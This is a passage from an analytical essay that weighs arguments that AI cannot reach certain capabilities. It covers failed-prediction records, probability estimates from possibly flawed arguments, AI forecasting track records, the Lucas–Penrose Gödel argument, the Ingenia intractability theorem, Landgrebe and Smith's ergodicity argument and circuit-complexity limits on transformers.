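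### Records of failure and lists of failures

A long record of failed attempts is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose we start with even odds that something is possible and that, if it is, each decade of attempts has a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance that ten decades in a row all fail is then 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and

P(possible, after a century of failure) = (0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26

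A century of failure has only halved the probability, and even this assumes that the decades are independent. Lens makers ran into Abbe's limit for more than a century, but they were all trying to make better lenses, so their later failures added little evidence. Failures count for more when people have tried many different approaches. Inventors have tried to get perpetual motion from weights, magnets and floats, and physicists have tried to break the second law of thermodynamics with thought experiments such as Maxwell's demon.

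Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from those that need insight. People can often predict how long grind will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when they wrote in 2014. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026.

Lists of failed predictions mislead in the other direction, because people collect the predictions that failed and have little interest in the ones that were right. If experts call a thousand things impossible and are right about 990 of them, a book about the other ten will make experts look unreliable.

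The compilers sometimes misread their examples too. Mortimer Taube, a librarian who designed indexing systems and wrote an early attack on AI, said in 1960 that machines cannot play chess any more than they can play football. He thought that playing a game included seeing the board as people see it, and he did not deny that a machine could choose good moves. His account of chess was poor, since blind people play it, but the programs that later beat champions don't refute it.

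### Nerve, imagination and knowledge

In one of the best-known collections of failed predictions, Clarke sorted them into two kinds. In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. Clarke put Newcomb and Bickerton in this group. In a "failure of imagination", the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't allow for them. Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element has its own pattern of lines in the spectrum of light, and Kirchhoff found such patterns in sunlight.

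These two kinds roughly match faults that critics could see at the time and faults that only later discoveries exposed. But the boundary is less sharp than Clarke thought. He wrote that no one could have imagined the spectroscope, yet Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight by 1814 and later found different ones in starlight. Comte could have known about the lines, though not that they identify elements.

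Clarke also proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. This is bad advice about what to believe. Clarke drew the law from a collection of failed predictions, and anyone following it would have sided with the inventors of perpetual-motion machines against the Paris Academy. His own list of things that people had long expected includes flying machines and spaceships, but also levitation, telepathy and communication with the dead.

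The physicist David Deutsch relies on a general principle instead. In a passage reproduced in the reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he argues that every physical transformation, including one that must be completed in a given time with given resources, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. If no amount of knowledge could bring about some transformation, he reasons, that would be a regularity in nature, and its explanation would itself be a law of nature. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics are insurmountable obstacles to creating knowledge.

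Deutsch's principle suggests that someone who thinks no machine of any kind will ever do something should be able to name the law of nature that forbids it, and Newcomb could not. But *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* acknowledges that the principle is close to a tautology, that people can solve a problem if they know how. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the knowledge. It also doesn't apply to narrower claims, because a critic who thinks that one kind of neural network cannot do something needs only a fact about that kind of network.

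### Dreyfus and the computers of 1965

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a good argument of this narrower kind, but he made it too broad. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he criticised the AI programs of the time, most of which applied explicit rules to symbols. He argued that people recognise objects without knowing how they do it, and use context to interpret ambiguous sentences. He did not think the programs could do either. He also predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade as researchers met unexpected difficulties.

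Armstrong and colleagues consider Dreyfus's criticisms "astoundingly prescient", and often right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser (2016), who had expected the report to be poor, largely agreed after reading it. Dreyfus was right that strong chess programs were a long way off, though he lost a game to a program himself in 1967.

Dreyfus mistakenly inferred a limit when he wrote that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014, Armstrong and colleagues could point to digital computers that beat everyone at chess, translated most passages well enough to follow and won *Jeopardy!* Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the day. His argument is good if we read it that way, but it doesn't cover computers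 programmed differently.

Readers of Dreyfus's report would have judged it better by asking which computers each of his claims covered than by relying on his reputation. He was an outsider contradicting the people who built the machines, and Armstrong and colleagues think readers in 1965 had many reasons to reject his predictions, although they would have been wrong to do so.

### From an argument to a probability

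*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to estimate a probability from an argument that might be wrong. The paper is about reports on unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability of disaster is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

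For an argument that AI cannot have some capability C, the formula is

P(C) = P(C | sound) × P(sound) + P(C | unsound) × P(unsound)

where P(C | sound) means the probability of C if the argument is sound. A sound impossibility argument leaves no chance of C, so the first term is zero. What remains is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of the capability if there is one.

Suppose an argument needs three independent premises, and each is 90% likely to be true. All three are true with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that at least one is false is about 0.27. If the capability has even odds in that case, its probability is 0.27 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14, or about one in seven. Someone who finds every premise convincing should still not treat the capability as impossible.

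The premises may not be independent, since all three may depend on the same picture of how a language model works. If they are either all true or all false, the chance of a flaw is only 0.1, and the capability has a probability of 0.05.

Ord and colleagues also give some evidence of how common flaws are. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher. Small risks also add up. One safety argument for an accelerator had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Arguments about AI that depend on disputed philosophical premises are presumably much less reliable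 than this.

An argument can be flawed in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculation. The first two correspond roughly to the limiting principle and the bridging premise. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

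Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, 20 to 40 million years, is harder to classify. He assumed that the Earth had cooled from a molten state. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. But Kelvin's former assistant John Perry objected in 1895 that heat might move through the deep interior much faster than Kelvin assumed, and geophysicists have since argued that this assumption was the larger error. If so, the main fault was in Kelvin's model, and Perry found it at the time.

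The next table applies the formula to several kinds of argument. The inputs are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| Case | Chance of a flaw | Chance of the target if there is a flaw | Probability of the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wheel that runs for ever and does work without fuel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Three independent premises at 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
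| Two independent arguments of that kind | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| A proved theorem with a bridging premise at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A refuted argument, with a target at even odds | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A refuted argument, with a far-fetched target | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Perpetual motion earns almost no credence because both factors are tiny. Even if conservation of energy fails somewhere, it is very unlikely to fail in a wheel made of levers and weights, where engineers have checked it many times. Physicists disagree about whether the universe as a whole conserves energy as it expands, but nobody thinks this will help anyone build a perpetual motion machine.

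Trust in a single argument could not produce such a low figure. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* argues that someone who is 99% sure an argument is sound can use it to divide a probability by a hundred at most, however small the probability the argument itself gives. Reaching a lower probability takes more arguments or an outcome that was already unlikely. Ord and colleagues praise the use of several arguments in a study of whether an accelerator could make a dangerous black hole. The study argued that such a black hole would evaporate, that one that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose its electric charge, and that a stable, neutral one able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

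In the fourth row, almost all the doubt comes from the bridging premise rather than the theorem, so rechecking the proof would not change the result much. Von Neumann's readers were in this position, and so is anyone who reads a correct theorem about AI without knowing whether it applies to real systems.

Refuting an argument against a target removes that argument's effect on the target's probability, but doesn't make the target likely. Someone who has answered every objection to a proposal still has to give a reason to expect it to work. Earman and Norton may be right that Landauer's defence of the second law is circular, but this gives us almost no reason to expect a working Maxwell's demon, because most of the evidence for the law comes from elsewhere. The last row of the table covers targets like this.

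### Forecasts that were too low

To use the formula, we need a rough estimate of how likely a capability would be if the argument against it failed. Existence proofs and forecasts help, though forecasters have made large mistakes about AI in both directions.

In 2022, a forecasting tournament brought together 169 people, including experts in fields such as AI and "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier contests. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Google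 DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points in July 2025, enough for gold.

This surprise was part of a pattern, so it was probably not just bad luck. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. They were not pessimistic about all technology, since they overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. Across all the tournament's questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

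*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 predicted the best model would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Many of them thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a top-ranked open mathematical problem in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts a better forecast by the computer scientist Christian Szegedy in 2020. Computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so Szegedy extrapolated that they would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. His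 colleagues took it as a joke because he had only two data points.

### Forecasts that were too high

Early AI forecasts erred in the opposite direction, expecting too much too soon. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College and thought ten people could make a significant advance there on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues note that this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, because the four knew more about computing than almost anyone. Two years later Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978.

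Muehlhauser warns that later writers exaggerate early optimism about AI. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Published forecasts are also a poor sample of what people believed, since researchers with modest expectations had little reason to publish them.

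Predicted dates for human-level AI have been especially unreliable. Armstrong and colleagues looked at 95 predictions made from 1950 to 2012 and found no sign that they were converging, or that experts' predictions differed from anyone else's. More than a third of the predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

People who score their own predictions tend to be generous. Nine volunteers assessed the predictions the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". A review Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108.

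Bold predictions still fail. By September 2026, the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026) had settled five predictions and counted four as wrong, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its score has the same weakness as Clarke's collection.

More careful optimists have come closer. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had co-written the scenario, later raised that figure to 75%. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months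 ahead of the scenario. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

The best forecasts have been short-term ones about things that people already measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025, most of whom expected AI to advance quickly. Their median forecast for very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best AI score was 40.7%. The forecasts were too high for one programming test, and far too low for a computer security test and for AI companies' revenue. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI's capabilities well have done much worse on politics and culture.

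These records tell us much more about claims that AI won't develop a capability by a given date than about claims that it never will. The computer chess champion Simon predicted arrived in 1997, thirty years late, which counts against his date but not against his view that a machine could do it. The field's missed deadlines therefore give little support to arguments that a capability is impossible. When scores on a skill are already rising and the argument against AI developing it fails, the recent record suggests giving the capability good odds. Introspection and having goals have no such trend to extend until people agree on how to measure them.

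## Arguments that human-level AI cannot be built or learned

J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument covers every machine that anyone could program. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check any proof. For every such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F did prove G, then F could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false. F would then be inconsistent, because it would prove both a statement and its opposite. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

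Lucas used this to argue that no machine can match a human mind:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove everything that a certain mathematician can. It follows fixed rules, so what it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, because the mathematician is.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot prove the sentence G for its own system.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
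5. The mathematician therefore knows something that the machine cannot prove, which contradicts the first step.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

The trouble is in the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of the mathematician's reasoning, so the mathematician would have to know that this reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. Hilary Putnam made this reply to an earlier version of the argument in 1960. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of their own systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of logic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902, and a system that W. V. Quine published in 1940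 was found to be inconsistent about two years later.

Mathematicians have good reasons to trust some systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and can see that the Gödel sentences of those systems are true. They see this by reasoning in a stronger system, which a machine can also do. But a system that captured everything one person could prove would probably be too long and messy for anyone to read, let alone vouch for.

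Lucas answered that people count as consistent because they withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. A program can do this too, but Lucas's argument requires a program that only lists the theorems of one fixed system, and a program that withdraws claims does not fit that description. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this doesn't show that everyone else has a more powerful mind.

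Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. The 1994 version imagines mathematicians who learn that a formal system F captures all their reasoning. They believe their reasoning is sound, so they conclude that F is sound and that its Gödel sentence, which F cannot prove, is true. David Chalmers replied that Penrose wrongly assumes the mathematicians can be certain of their own soundness, since this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not they are machines.

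Penrose inferred that the brain must use undiscovered physics. According to Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Penrose allows that thinking may be a computational process, but one that no Turing machine could carry out. If he is right, brains can do something that computers can't. But no experiment has shown a brain doing this, so the case for it depends on the Gödel argument.

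Even a sound version of the argument would show only that a machine cannot prove one kind of sentence about itself. The argument applies to Claude, which runs on ordinary computers, yet Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They argue that nobody can find the right program by training on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take far too long.

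They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data, can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the task is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

Each piece of data is a pair: a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, and something that a person did in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

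probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the score from guessing at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if one behaviour in four is human-like, guessing scores 25%. With situations of 100 digits and a margin of 1/n², a program that scored 25.01% would pass. Dr. Ingenia only needs to succeed with a probability that meets the same kind of condition, not every time.

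To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The data are pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit. The source of the pairs is guaranteed to be one of two kinds:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of that size predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

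If n is 10,000 and δ is 1/2, the extra term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so programs of the second kind are practically no better than coin flips. The problem is to work out which kind of source produced the data. This can be hard even though the two kinds are so different, because a hidden rule can make y look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

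Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and run the learning method on the pairs.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best score.
4. If the best score is clearly above 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

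If a perfect program exists, the learning method will find one that beats chance by a margin the tests can detect, and if none exists, no method can find a program that does. The tests are also quick, since telling a score of 51% from one of 50%, for example, takes only tens of thousands of pairs. An efficient learning method would therefore give an efficient solution to an NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe that no such solution exists, even one that uses random choices. If they are right, no such learning method exists either.

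Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and expect careful tests to expose them. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind one ability at a time, because building the parts and combining them efficiently would solve the intractable problem.

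### Data that need not come from people

The theorem is about a much more general problem than learning from people. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the paper presenting the theorem uses one symbol for two sources of data. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, the data come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a program can sample efficiently, because Perfect-vs-Chance allows this. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the reduction would not work.

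A method that had to work for every such source would indeed be intractable. But this shows only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. One example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the outputs look random.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument would also rule out tasks that machines can learn. If "what people do in a situation" is replaced with "the correct label for a photograph", every step of the proof stays the same. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition, yet a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The same substitution would also imply that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale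 from 0 to 255.

Human text makes the problem clearer because the theorem sets such a low bar. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so a blind guess at the next token of a human-written text would be right about once in 50,000 tries, and GPT-2 is right far more often. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but language models generally predict the next token better when they have more of the preceding text.

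The best defence of the proof is that it allows only data that an efficient process could generate, and the human brain is presumably such a process. Guerzhoy answers that this condition excludes very little. It permits gibberish that no person would write, and it doesn't account for the structure in what people do, such as the fact that their chess moves follow the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy thinks it is far from obvious that human behaviour includes the hard cases just because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. Learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps, and the task becomes unfair if the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code. People can't learn to predict coded messages without the key either, so failing at this doesn't make a machine less than human.

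A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and a reduction that produces data that fits the definition. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to photographs, in which nearby points are related and an object can appear anywhere. A proof would have to show that no practical method has a bias suited to human behaviour. If it relied on a specially chosen part of human behaviour, it would also have to show why failing to learn that part matters.

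Guerzhoy doesn't claim that machines can learn human-level intelligence, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable, so their reply to people who call it inevitable still holds. But an engineer can reasonably expect a method to work without proof that it will.

Guerzhoy's later paper raises another difficulty, based on the existence of humans. If no physical process can efficiently produce creatures with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This doesn't refute the theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, but it does count against the broader claim that *creating* such minds is intractable, especially since van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr. Ingenia to use any method.

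Even a repaired argument would only be about imitating people. Dr. Ingenia's program passes by doing what a person might do, so a chess program that played far better than any person could score badly. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like or human-level" AI as one target, but a machine could be as capable as a person without behaving like one.

In the later *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij use the 2024 paper's term "makeism" for the belief that people can rebuild a mind in a computer and understand it by doing so. They argue that cognitive scientists who compare neural networks with brains often make this mistake. The claim that nobody can rebuild a mind this way depends on the theorem. They also doubt that a working copy would explain the original, since two very different programs can produce the same behaviour, and this objection would hold even without the theorem.

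### Ergodicity and the missing model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a claim from their book of 2022, that no machine will ever have artificial general intelligence. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment, which keeps changing and never settles into equilibrium.
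3. Such systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past does not reliably represent their future.
4. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, and no computer can reproduce it.

A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. In symbols,

(1/T) ∫ X(t) dt, from 0 to T, approaches E[X] as T grows

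where the left side is the average over time for one case and E[X] is the average across all cases. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so following one molecule shows the same thing as a snapshot of them all.

They illustrate the opposite with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss together multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents.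 Only about 14% of players end up ahead, and a few very lucky ones hold most of the money.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training lowers a model's average loss on a set of examples, and statistical theory guarantees similar results on new examples only if they come from the same source. They argue that if human life is non-ergodic, new examples will always come from a different source, so the guarantee will never apply.

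But a non-ergodic process can be easy to predict. One example is a machine that tosses a coin once and then displays the result forever. The process is non-ergodic because half of all such machines show heads, while any single machine shows heads either always or never. Anyone who has seen the machine's display once can predict what it will show from then on.

Even Peters's gamble is easy to model and to play well. A program that staked only a quarter of its money each round would multiply its wealth by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss. Its wealth would typically grow by about 0.6% a round, since √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006.

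Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, and that what matters is whether there are recurrent patterns. If so, the argument depends on a lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity doesn't establish. Conversation, driving and laboratory work all contain some recurring patterns, and only evidence can show whether they contain enough. Guerzhoy similarly argues that whether learning in general works is a fact about our universe, so an argument that it cannot work needs evidence about our universe.

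The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make failure certain. Nothing guarantees that a doctor trained on last year's patients will treat next year's correctly, but most doctors do.

### Universal approximation and the simulation of physics

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith sometimes appeal to a theorem from 1989 about what neural networks can represent. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε above zero. The universal approximation theorem implies that there is a network with one hidden layer,

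g(x) = C σ(Ax + b)

that differs from f by less than ε everywhere in the region. A, b and C contain the network's weights, and σ is a fixed function that each hidden unit applies to its input. It can be almost any continuous function, but not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, the critics say, then some network can produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They add that it covers a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas the world is open and keeps changing. A network that matches a curve perfectly between 0 and 10, for example, may be useless at 20. They are right that the theorem cannot show that machines will become intelligent. It does counter the claim that neural networks are too simple to represent intelligent behaviour, and Guerzhoy notes that it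 moves such disputes from what a network can represent to what it can learn.

Other critics appeal to physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed what people now call the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The computer has to be a quantum one, since Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine can't do this in the strict sense he meant. A closed quantum system changes over a time t according to

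U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy. A brain is a finite physical system, so in principle a computer could simulate one.

Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that the mind is anything more than physical. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody can measure what the simulation would need, which is the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the brain's surroundings. The second reply is a good objection to a plan for copying a brain particle by particle, but AI developers have no such plan. The critics used physics to show that no law forbids a thinking machine, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulation in principle is compatible with their position. They deny only that anyone could obtain the model, so "mathematically impossible", their phrase for their conclusion,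 is much too strong.

Their third reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. But a person cannot predict an open environment either. If an exact simulation of a scientist's brain could receive questions and answer them as the scientist would, it would have general intelligence, even if it was bad at forecasting.

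### Competent behaviour without a full model

Landgrebe and Smith believe that reproducing intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work. Their evidence is that drugs and diseases that disturb only part of the brain can seriously impair it. This shows that brains depend on their parts, but not that a different kind of machine needs the same parts, just as a bird's inability to fly with a broken wing doesn't show that an aeroplane must have feathers.

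They accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems, such as language models, which produce mostly correct syntax. The question is then how much a collection of partial models can do. A chess program has no model of a grandmaster's brain, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather or the people who open the windows. Each machine needs only enough information to choose a good action, and it can correct itself when it gets new information.

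The argument also seems to imply that brains can't learn. A child has limited experience, all of it from the past, and grows up into a world that keeps changing. If nothing could learn to behave well from such data, people couldn't either.

Near the end of their paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that nobody can model complex non-ergodic processes mathematically, but that the brain can respond to them adequately "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence.

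This reply undermines Landgrebe and Smith's argument. If a brain responds well to the world without an adequate mathematical model of it, then good responses do not require such a model. They would need to explain why computers require one when brains don't. They can't appeal to unknown physics, as Penrose did, because they say they don't dispute that a complex system's dynamics are computable once known. Saying that the brain responds without preparation is also an exaggeration, since people have years of childhood behind them and a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

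### Flawed tests and new problems

Landgrebe and Smith are more careful about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They discuss SWE-bench Verified, in which models must fix real bugs in published software. The best systems scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them, and also found that models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

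Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while a test that rejects correct solutions lowers it. When SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes unpublished code, came out, leading models scored roughly 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the new problems were also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only some of the difference.

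They concede that none of this proves their thesis that no machine will *ever* have general intelligence. A faulty test shows only that one measurement is unreliable. Models also keep improving on tests that are harder to contaminate.

But they also predict that well-designed tests with fresh material will count against AI, because, they say, machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training data. They predicted this on 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. No model could have memorised that proof, since nobody had found one before. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

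These results refute the prediction as Landgrebe and Smith worded it, but they are weaker evidence about the main thesis, which concerns open-ended settings. In mathematics, explicit rules determine whether each step is correct, and Landgrebe and Smith have always distinguished systems that explicit equations can capture from complex ones. Software development is closer to the settings they have in mind, because a program has to work alongside other programs and with people who use it in unexpected ways. They cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of what can go wrong, but acknowledge that language models are very effective at this work if people carefully review the output.

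## Mathematical limits on what a language model can compute

Lucas, van Rooij and colleagues, and Landgrebe and Smith made arguments about machines or learning in general. Other researchers have proved limits on one design, the transformer. The strongest of these proofs are correct, but they apply to an idealised transformer that may differ from the ones people use.

### Steps that must follow one another

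Each layer of a transformer processes all positions at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. A model with 80 layers can therefore perform only about 80 steps in sequence before it outputs a token. A longer prompt increases the amount of work in each step but not the number of steps.

Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in one or more bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. These circuits use NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY gates; a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't grow with the input's length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The class includes adding, multiplying and sorting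 numbers, so this limit doesn't explain why ordinary training failed to teach models four-digit multiplication.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They replaced each layer with a short stack of gates. Attention averages over up to n positions, where n is the length of the input, and a circuit of some constant depth a can add n numbers. A transformer with d layers then becomes a circuit of depth

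3 + (9 + 2a)d

which does not depend on n. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have a length in bits proportional to log n. This is generous to the model, because real ones usually work with 16 bits or fewer at every input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that a fixed number of bits shrinks the class further, to problems that constant-depth circuits can solve without MAJORITY gates.

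To see what may lie outside TC⁰, imagine five cups in a row, A B C D E, and a prompt that lists shuffles:

1. Swap the first two cups, which gives B A C D E.
2. Move the last cup to the front, which gives E B A C D.
3. Swap the second and third cups, which gives E A B C D.

A person with a notepad can follow any number of shuffles of five objects by writing down the current order, one of 120 possibilities, after each shuffle. A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps has to process the whole list of shuffles in its fixed number of layers.

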